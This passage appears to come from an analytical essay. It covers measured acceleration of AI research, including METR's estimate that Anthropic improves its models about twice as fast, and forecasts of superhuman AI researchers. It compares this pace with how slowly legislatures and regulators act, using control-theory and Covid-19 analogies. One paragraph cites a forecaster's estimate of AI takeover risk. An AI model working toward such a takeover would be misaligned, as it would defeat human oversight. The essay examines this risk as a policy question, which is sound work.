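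Effects can be abrupt even when an index rises smoothly. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, AI produced a surge of mathematical results in October 2026 that Christiano thinks surpassed the previous decade. His judgment is about the results and doesn't measure the systems behind them, but the surge does fit the task formula. People set the pace while they still had to find or repair the crucial step of a proof, and a modest further gain in the AI removed them from the process.

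### Nearly twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest look so far at whether the loop is already running inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to the end of October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined the company's data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

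METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgment was "around twice", and it said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September and a later one of 1.7 for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models that the public cannot use. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

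METR then asked how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, so it ruled out compute growth as the cause. Staff described large gains from AI, mostly as an assistant and not yet as an independent researcher. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

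In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Four-fifths of METR's acceleration also comes to about 1.7, but the two figures are rough and come from different companies, so the match may be a coincidence. By the task formula, 1.7 is the speed-up from AI that does about 40% of the research.

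There are good reasons to doubt the size of METR's result. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give an acceleration of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Naam adds that Anthropic started behind and was partly catching up, which would make its slope steeper than the frontier's. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

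The public cannot resolve these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He said publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know by exactly how much.

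### A steeper line or a step

The same scores leave some doubt about whether progress jumped once or sped up. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first tested in the spring of 2026, was a new class of model above its previous largest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, because their scores keep rising faster than before.

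*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart from METR's report and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. On that reading, part of the acceleration METR measured was a one-time gain from a larger model, and the lasting change is smaller. The chart has too few points to distinguish well between a jump and a steeper slope, but the difference matters for the next year because a steeper slope continues, while a jump does not repeat by itself.

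Neither reading shows that the loop is compounding. If the pace doubles and then stays constant, progress on the index is still a straight line, only steeper. Compounding would mean that the pace keeps rising as each new model joins the research, and one year of faster progress cannot establish that. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further gains over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

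### What forecasters now expect

Anthropic's safety policy has a formal threshold for this, called dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks it already has. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

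The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level their scenario did not reach until five months later. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their update relies heavily on METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration. If AI caused only half of it, AI would be making progress about 1.45 times as fast.

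Christiano reached a similar view by another route. In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he argued that AI research resembles mathematics closely enough for the same surge to happen there, although it is messier and needs more compute. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years. In his interview with Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that AI had moved much faster than he anticipated.

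The process Christiano describes is still gradual, with automation adding more and better labour to AI research each month. It could still fail the test for a slow takeoff that he gave in 2018, because no four-year doubling of world output is under way. If superintelligence arrived within a year and output doubled in the next, the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

Naam thinks these forecasters mistake benchmarks for research. He used records from OpenAI and Google of how often AI agents finish real tasks inside the companies. After adjusting in the AI's favour for impossible tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The horizons that forecasters infer from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers,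 and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A constant gap would also matter less than it seems, because a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about twenty months at the current rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He estimates that OpenAI's real horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. From March to October, its agents went from completing 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks to 46%, and from 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks to 35%. They did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Agents are succeeding at some longer tasks but still fail too often at short ones to be left unsupervised. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but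 only 25% of those in writing code for the systems that run finished models. Under the task formula, such weak spots matter because the share of the work that people must still do sets the overall speed.

Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees with sceptics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this limits how useful they are at work. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), does not expect full automation until about 2040. But he gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

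## How long do legislatures and regulators take to act?

Several forecasters now think AI could be doing most AI research by 2027. If they are right, it matters how quickly governments can react. Response time runs from the first evidence that could justify action to the enforcement of a rule. Officials have to notice the problem, decide to act and draft a rule. A legislature or agency then has to pass the rule, which often takes effect only after companies have had time to prepare. The regulator also has to hire staff and start enforcing the rule.

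### From evidence to enforcement

Official statistics usually start when an institution publishes a proposal or puts a rule on its agenda, so they leave out much of the time spent noticing a problem and deciding to act, which can take years. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, trace American privacy law back to 1965, when the Johnson administration proposed a single database of federal records. Experts warned Congress that computerised records could harm privacy, and the plan was abandoned. A government committee drew up privacy principles in 1973, and Congress wrote them into the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act came nine years after the database proposal and covered only federal agencies, not companies.

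Agencies can also be slow to start after a legislature has told them to act. *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the Federal Aviation Administration began most of its rulemakings within two years of an order from Congress or a safety recommendation. A study of the US Interior Department described in The Regulatory Review found that the median time from a statute to the first draft rule was just over a year when Congress had delegated a narrow power, but many years when the power was broad. This is a problem for AI, because legislators who do not yet know what the risks will be have good reason to delegate broad powers.

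Some of these stages can overlap. Suppose drafting takes a year, passing the law takes two, building up a regulator takes eighteen months, and companies need two years to comply. One after another, these stages take six and a half years. If the draft is already written and the regulator hires while companies prepare, they take four. A government with the money could save more time by hiring before the law passes. But companies rarely spend much on compliance until they have seen the final text, and no regulator can enforce a rule before it applies.

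### Ordinary durations

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve it. Their negotiators usually settle their differences in trilogues, closed meetings that the Commission also attends. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the 415 laws signed between 2019 and 2024.

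In the United States, federal agencies write most of the detailed rules, using powers that statutes give them. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) followed 16 important rules from start to finish. Two other groups have timed more rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group that generally wants more regulation, timed economically significant rules, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, which wants less regulation, timed 361 major rules published between 2005 and 2014.

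The table gives individual cases for statutes and treaties because an average would be of little use. Most bills never pass, and treaties differ too much from one another.

| Instrument | Measured from and to | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| EU law, all 415 | Proposal to signature | 20 months on average |
| EU law agreed at first reading | Proposal to signature | 17 months on average |
| EU law agreed at early second reading | Proposal to signature | 39 months on average |
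| EU law under the urgent procedure | Proposal to signature | 1.7 months on average |
| US federal rule, GAO's 16 cases | Agency's own start to final rule | About 4 years on average, ranging from about 1 to nearly 14 |
| US federal rule, Public Citizen's count | First listing on the official agenda to final rule | About 2.5 years on average |
| US federal rule, Cato Institute's count | First listing on the official agenda to final rule | 401 days at the median |
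| US statute | Introduction to signature | 8 days (March 2020 relief act); 7½ months (Dodd–Frank financial reform, 2010) |
| Treaty | Opening for signature to entry into force | 6 months (Paris Agreement); 20 months (Non-Proliferation Treaty); over 4 years (Chemical Weapons Convention); not in force after 30 years (Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty) |

The three American figures differ by a factor of almost four, mostly because each group counted differently. Cato used a median, and a few very slow rules pull an average up without moving the median much. Of Cato's 361 rules, 46% took less than a year, but 40 took more than five years. Cato also included 22 rules that agencies had published without proposing them first, though leaving those out only raises the median to 440 days. GAO counted from an earlier point, when the agency itself considered work to have begun.

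GAO's 16 rules also came mainly from agencies that regulate health, safety and the environment. The four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission took just over a year on average, compared with five and a half years for those from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven for those from the Food and Drug Administration. Cato found a similar spread. The federal health insurance agency typically finished a major rule in just over a year. The workplace safety agency, which expects industry to resist, published only four in the whole period, and they took a decade on average. A safety rule for the most advanced AI models would be technical and contested, so the slower agencies are probably the better guide.

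Ordinary EU laws seem to have taken about two months longer to pass in this term than in the previous one, while urgent laws became common. Parliament used its urgent procedure for 61 files in this term, mostly because of Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Without those files, the average rises from 17 to 20 months for laws agreed at first reading, and to 24 months for all laws. In the previous term, when Parliament hardly used the urgent procedure, the first-reading average was 18 months (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

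The treaty figures leave out the negotiations. The United States submitted its first draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1965, so the treaty took about four and a half years in all. Governments can shorten the last stage by applying a treaty before everyone has approved it. Between 2019 and 2024, the EU provisionally applied over a quarter of its international agreements before Parliament could vote.

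### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and credit scoring, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Its timetable shows how long it can take for a proposed law to be enforced.

| Date | What happened or will happen | Months since the proposal |
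|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign it | 38 |
| August 2024 | It enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | The bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
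| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems inside products apply | 87 |

The Act took 38 months from proposal to signature, nearly twice the average for all EU laws in that term. The rest of the table covers the more than four years it takes for all its parts to apply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an EU law's "entry into force" often only begins a transition, and that regulators can enforce the law once it is "applicable". Measuring the response only up to August 2024, when the Act entered into force, leaves out most of the time it took.

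The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) describes how the Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. The Commission's proposal did not include it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. The duties on such models applied 32 months after that release, and the power to fine their makers applied after 44. The EU would probably have taken longer if it had not already been negotiating a bill that legislators could add to. Someone who thinks GPT-3, released in 2020, was already sufficient evidence would count about six years until the power to fine applied.

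A rule can take effect before anyone is able to enforce it. The EU AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. According to Data Protection Report, member states had until August 2026 to set up the national authorities that enforce the bans, and those authorities got their powers only then. For the eighteen months in between, companies were bound by the bans but faced little risk of being punished for breaking them.

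The high-risk duties came later still because the EU postponed them. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2026 and to systems inside products from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved both dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay: technical standards and national authorities were both late. The standards explain in detail how to comply, and companies that follow them can presume that they meet the law. In effect, work that should have been done during the transition period was unfinished at its end.

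The EU took about eight months to pass this amendment, compared with 38 for the original law. The amendment was a much smaller change, and the August deadline left no room for delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU had only given itself more time. Her complaint is that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, not that the EU acted too slowly.

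The sixteen-month postponement may also permanently exempt high-risk systems released during that time. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start will be covered only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards.

Other parts of the Act went ahead or became stricter. The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule and gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, the power to investigate and inspect companies, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from December 2026. That is about a year after the Commission proposed the package, so the EU can add a narrow prohibition to an existing law and apply it in about a year.

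### State laws

American states have been faster. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, was signed that September, and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025, passed the legislature in June, and was signed in December. It takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after its introduction. Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in July 2026, but its requirement for independent audits starts only in 2028.

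The difference in speed reflects what the laws require. The California and New York laws make the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to state officials, as Ramzanali and Lenhart explain. A company can publish a document it has already written, and a state needs few staff to receive it. Audits, by contrast, require auditors who know how to test such models and someone to decide who qualifies. California will face the same problem, because it plans to designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks.

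State laws are therefore evidence that a legislature can require disclosure within one or two years, but weaker evidence that it can restrict what developers build as quickly. Ramzanali and Lenhart also doubt that legislatures can easily build on disclosure laws later. They compare these laws to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, each of which makes the next change harder. In their view, the laws rely on a regulator with deep technical and legal capacity, and none exists.

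### Laws passed in weeks

Legislatures sometimes act much faster. On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft law to let it spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices plunged. Congress then passed a revised version, which President Bush signed on 3 October, thirteen days after the first draft. On 19 March 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of the economy, Senate leaders introduced a relief bill of about $2 trillion. The Senate passed it 96–0, and President Trump signed it on 27 March.

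The EU has also passed some laws quickly. On 3 May 2023, the Commission proposed a law to speed up ammunition production for Ukraine, and the institutions signed it on 20 July. Another law, which allowed the Commission to vote for a capital increase at the European Investment Fund, took just over five weeks in late 2020.

In each case almost everyone could see the emergency, so legislators did not need persuading. Existing institutions could carry out the law. The Treasury ran the bank rescue, and in 2020 banks made forgivable loans to small businesses through an agency that already guaranteed small-business loans. Some of the drafting was also done in advance, as when Treasury officials wrote a bank rescue plan in April 2008, five months before they needed it. The European laws were limited in scope, and some were temporary.

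The bank rescue also shows how much harder it is to regulate quickly than to spend quickly. Congress approved the money within three weeks of Lehman's collapse, but did not pass Dodd–Frank, the law that reformed financial regulation, until July 2010. Agencies then had to write the detailed rules. Cato counted 26 major ones by the end of 2012, which it regarded as fast, but the set was still incomplete more than four years after the collapse.

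An emergency law on AI could work quickly or slowly, depending on what it requires. Ordering a company to stop selling a model takes little more than a legal power and an official willing to use it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its existing export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and lifted the restriction within weeks. A law that required developers to prove that a model is safe would need tests, standards and people able to judge the results, and a legislature can't create those in a week.

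Acting quickly has drawbacks. Eleven days after the rescue became law, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, and in November it dropped its plan to buy mortgage assets. It could change its plans only because Congress had given it very broad powers. The 2020 loan programme ran out of money in thirteen days. Congress had to add more, and changed the terms in June. The agency's inspector general later estimated that $64 billion of the loans, about 8% of the total, were potentially fraudulent. Many economists would still defend both laws, because waiting would have done more harm.

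The European Parliament has its own concerns about fast procedures. Its committees had little chance to examine urgent files, and since 2024 anyone asking for the urgent procedure has had to justify the request in detail. Parliament objected more strongly to Article 122 of the EU treaty, which lets the Council adopt emergency economic measures without it. The Commission made 14 proposals under that article between 2020 and 2023, compared with five in the preceding decade.

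American agencies can also publish rules without first proposing them. GAO examined 123 major rules issued this way and found that agencies often asked for comments afterwards but did not always respond to them. Cato, which thinks agencies already make rules too easily, argues that analysis suffers when they hurry. Evidence from the courts is consistent with this. According to *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, rules that agencies finish more quickly appear more likely to be overturned when challenged. A rule that a court strikes down after two years may therefore take longer overall than one written slowly.

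A crisis can also produce a law that is too narrow. Ramzanali and Lenhart give the example of the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which Congress passed after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's video rental history. The act protects little beyond video privacy.

### Procedure and disagreement

These fast laws went through much the same institutions as slow ones, so they help to separate the delay required by procedure from the delay caused by disagreement. In the spring of 2020, Congress passed its relief act in eight days. Later that year the parties no longer agreed, though the members, the president and the procedure were the same. Congress spent months in a standoff over a further $900 billion before passing that too, as Pew Research Center notes.

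In the EU, a law can pass in five weeks or stay blocked for a decade. Governments in the Council held up a directive on the share of women on company boards for ten years. A 2016 proposal on coordinating social security is still unfinished. Negotiators reached provisional deals on it in 2019 and 2021, but national governments rejected both. Disagreement doesn't explain all of the difference, since the five-week law was also shorter than the AI Act. But the fastest cases show that the formal steps alone take only a month or two.

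Formal limits account for little of the time in the United States as well. The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a bill after receiving it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presenting Measures to the President for Approval*, although Congress may take as long as it likes to send it to him. Critics often blame delays in agency rules on the White House, which reviews significant drafts before agencies publish them. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, found that these reviews took 50 days on average between 1994 and 2011. A rule normally goes through two reviews, one as a proposal and one in final form, for a total of 100 days, or about 7% of the four years taken by the rules GAO studied.

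The Yackees, two political scientists, tested the effect of such requirements on a much larger scale, studying 14,495 federal rules begun between 1988 and 2006. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), agencies finished most of these rules well within two years. After allowing for other factors, the Yackees found that rules subject to White House review moved faster, possibly because agencies gave them more attention. Review was associated with extra delay only for the small number of rules already stuck for other reasons, such as political controversy.

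Other scholars reject this conclusion. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* argues that the people who know the agencies best overwhelmingly regard procedural delay as a serious problem. The Yackees' main test also covers only the time after an agency publishes its proposal. In GAO's 16 cases, agencies spent an average of about two and a half years before that point and about a year and a half after it. If analysis requirements slow the drafting, or deter agencies from starting at all, a study that begins at the proposal will miss much of the effect. The Yackees' result is good evidence that White House review is not what delays most rules, but weaker evidence that procedure as a whole has little effect.

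GAO's officials gave more ordinary reasons for delay: the subject was complex, another task became more urgent, or many people had to review the draft. By default, agencies only have to act "within a reasonable time", but Congress can set stricter deadlines (Hickey 2018, *Agency Delay*). The Yackees found that rules with deadlines moved faster. Even so, the aviation agency met its congressional deadlines in at most half of its rulemakings.

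A veto can delay a law and change what it requires, even after the bill has passed every other stage. In 2024 California's legislature took about seven months to pass SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down. The governor vetoed it that September. A year later he signed the state's first such law, SB 53, which was milder and based mainly on disclosure.

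Divided government may delay AI legislation in the United States. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for several AI safety measures, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while different parties control Congress and the presidency. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks they could get those votes for popular measures, such as protecting models from theft, but not yet for rules strong enough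 to slow development. Without enough votes to override a veto, a bill that Trump opposes would have to wait until he changed his mind or left office in January 2029.

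## Does a smooth takeoff with short doubling times outrun legislatures and regulators?

The time horizon of leading AI models has lately doubled about every four months, while the EU's AI Act took 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force. If a quantity doubles every D months and an institution takes L months to respond, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in that time. The table shows this growth for a doubling time of four months and for METR's first estimate of seven months.

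| Response time | A process that took about this long | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | US bank rescue, 2008 | 1.08 times | 1.05 times |
| 6 months | Paris Agreement, signature to entry into force | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 18 months | An EU law agreed at first reading | 23 times | 5.9 times |
| 39 months | EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 860 times | 48 times |

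These examples leave out the time that officials took to notice the problem and decide to act, so full response times would be longer.

The best models reached a horizon of about 16 hours, or two working days, in the spring of 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, a law that takes 18 months would arrive when it was about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. A law that takes 39 months would arrive when it was nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. The last figure extrapolates the current trend, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

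Small errors in the doubling time D matter much more over three years than over two weeks. When a law takes 39 months, not knowing whether horizons double every four months or every seven means an 18-fold uncertainty about the horizons of the systems it will apply to. Responding faster also has a disproportionate effect. With a four-month doubling time, cutting a response from 18 months to nine reduces the growth during it from 23-fold to just under fivefold.

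Every figure in the table comes from a smooth growth curve, and a discontinuity would only add to the growth. So a smooth takeoff can outrun a legislature. Whether it does depends on how many doublings happen before the legislature responds, and on whether the quantity that doubles is the one the law has to deal with. The best objections concern the second condition.

### When the doublings get shorter

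The table assumes a fixed doubling time, but doublings may get shorter if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months, so a law that takes 18 months would arrive two months before the formula reaches infinity.

| Months since the start | Growth with fixed four-month doublings | Growth with shortening doublings |
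|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 times | 3.0 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 17 times |
| 18 | 23 times | About 1,300 times |

Six months into the drafting, the two curves differ by less than 10%, a gap too small for METR to detect at present horizons. By month 18 they differ by a factor of more than 50, and the next doubling on the faster curve takes twelve days. If a legislature noticed only then that its law was out of date, it could not amend the law in time, even at the speed of the 2008 bank rescue.

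If a chip shortage kept doublings from getting any shorter after the fifth, growth by month 18 would be about 220-fold. That is much less than 1,300-fold, but still about ten times the growth if the doubling time had been constant from the start.

The ratio of 0.8 is only an example, but not an extreme one. It corresponds to an n of about 1.5 in the formula for software feedback, well within the range that Davidson and Houlden considered. The evidence so far does not show that doubling times keep shortening, since the fall from seven months to about four may have been a one-time change.

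### Correcting a rule after the fact

A government doesn't have to get a rule right the first time. It could pass a modest one, watch the results and adjust. Engineers call this feedback, and they have studied how delays in the information or the response affect it.

The simplest case is a quantity that grows exponentially while a controller pushes it down in proportion to its last measured size. If the controller acts at once, it only has to push a little harder than the growth. If it acts late, it is responding to an older, smaller reading, so a gentle push never catches up. A strong push does catch up, but the controller keeps responding to the earlier, higher readings after the quantity has started to fall. It then overshoots, and with enough delay each swing is larger than the last. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) gives a similar example, in which slowing the actuator,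 the part that carries out the controller's commands, is enough to make a working control system unstable, so that the controller amplifies the movements it is meant to damp.

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove that this kind of proportional correction, however strong, cannot stabilise a quantity growing at a rate ρ once the delay reaches 1/ρ. The doubling time is ln 2/ρ, so the limit is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, doubling times. During a delay of that length, an unchecked quantity grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

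Any entry above 2.7 in the first table therefore exceeds the limit. If the horizon doubles every four months, the longest workable delay is 5.8 months, so a six-month response is slightly too slow. If it doubles every seven months, the longest workable delay is ten months, so a six-month response is fast enough. Laws that take 18 or 39 months are too slow in both cases.

A regulator cannot make up for being late by being strict, because stronger corrections become unstable at shorter delays. Only the gentlest correction remains stable with a delay near 1.44 doublings. By the formula in the proof, a correction twice as strong as the growth becomes unstable at a delay of 0.87 doublings, and one five times as strong at 0.40.

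This only illustrates the problem for parliaments, because the proof assumes steady growth, a fixed and known delay, and a correction that acts directly on the quantity, changes continuously and can be as large as necessary. A law usually changes things in one step, and legislators can look ahead. Kunisch and Rodrigues themselves get around the delay by having the controller act on a prediction of where the system will be when the correction arrives. A drafter could likewise write a law for the systems expected in 18 months, but the prediction has to be good. If the drafter planned for seven-month doublings and the true figure was four months, horizons would grow 23-fold over that period instead of the expected sixfold.

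### Early 2020

The first months of the Covid-19 pandemic are an example of smooth, fast growth meeting institutions that can act within weeks. Infections multiplied at a fairly steady rate, without a sudden jump that surprised governments, and health ministries had daily figures and emergency powers.

Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, treated the pandemic as a problem in control theory. He fitted a simple model of transmission to four national outbreaks and estimated how quickly infections doubled at first and how long reports lagged behind them. Reports lagged because most people took a test only after they had serious symptoms, and laboratories then needed days to return results.

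| Outbreak | Initial doubling time of infections | Reporting delay | Doublings during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5 days | 12 days | 4.8 |
| Italy | 2.6 days | 9 days | 3.5 |
| France | 2.8 days | 12 days | 4.3 |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 days | 10 days | 2.9 |

Casella allowed another two to four days for governments to decide and act, which brought the total delay to 11 to 16 days, or roughly four or five doublings of infections at three days each. An AI law that takes 18 months to pass, the EU's ordinary speed, spans four and a half doublings of the time horizon. By this measure, the legislature is about as far behind as European governments were in March 2020, although time horizons double some forty times more slowly than infections did.

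Casella's own limit on the delay is much stricter than 1.44 doublings, because he wanted a policy that would still work if the authorities misjudged its strength. The total delay has to be under 0.225 doublings, which gives a regulator 27 days if horizons double every four months and about 48 days if they double every seven. Other epidemic models also have a limit, but a different one. In *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022), authorities adjust restrictions on movement using delayed information, and control fails once the delay exceeds about 1.6 times the average infectious period.

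Casella concluded that governments could not safely hold an epidemic at a chosen level by tightening and loosening restrictions, unless each infected person was infecting barely more than one other. The British government had followed such a strategy until 16 March 2020. Suppressing the virus with drastic measures was feasible, because a lockdown strong enough to make infections shrink does not need fine adjustment. He estimated that the number of people each case infected fell to 0.82 after Italy's lockdown and 0.74 after France's, but only to 0.97 after Britain's.

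Even after successful lockdowns, new reported cases kept rising for about as long as the reporting delay, and active cases grew for longer because patients took about a month to recover. Active cases peaked at eight times their lockdown level in Italy and ten times in France, so a government that waited until its hospitals were half full would have run out of beds. Casella thought that politicians without mathematical training might not see this until it was too late.

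He tuned the model by hand, assumed that people mix evenly and analysed only one family of controllers, so he could not rule out a better policy. Still, his distinction carries over to AI. Ordering companies to stop training a model is a blunt measure, like a lockdown, and officials can get it roughly right despite a long delay. Holding capability at a chosen level by repeatedly revising the rules requires much faster information and procedures.

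### What a week was worth

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated how many infections and deaths earlier control measures would have prevented. They fitted a model of transmission in American counties to reported infections, deaths and data on people's movements, then reran it with the same measures starting earlier. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness's May 2020 summary of the preprint, starting one to two weeks earlier would have avoided 62% of reported infections (95% confidence interval 55–68%) and 55% of reported deaths (46–62%) nationwide. Pei and colleagues also found that the longer authorities waited to reimpose measures after relaxing them, the stronger the rebound.

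A 62% reduction cuts infections by a factor of 2.6, or about 1.4 doublings. Cases in the United States were doubling every three days in late March, so a week should have made a difference of more than two doublings. The gap may be because people had begun to avoid one another before officials told them to. Casella saw signs of this in China and France, where growth slowed before the lockdowns could have had an effect.

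A counterfactual simulation also has to assume that people would have followed the same orders a week earlier, when the news reported far fewer deaths. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins accepted that small changes in timing could have made a large difference, but they objected that the study treated all measures as one, and thought the results applied mostly to dense metropolitan areas.

Models of other countries also predict more cases when interventions come later. According to *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, Yang and colleagues estimated 40,991 cases by the end of April if interventions had come five days earlier, and 351,874 if they had come five days later. That is an 8.6-fold difference over ten days, which corresponds to a doubling time of a little over three days. A German model gave at least a threefold difference for a five-day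 shift.

The observational evidence is weaker. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of the orders made only about a day's difference to how long cases and deaths took to peak, although the regions that acted latest took much longer. But the date of a peak is a poor guide to its height, because an epidemic that peaks a few days later after several more doublings is much larger.

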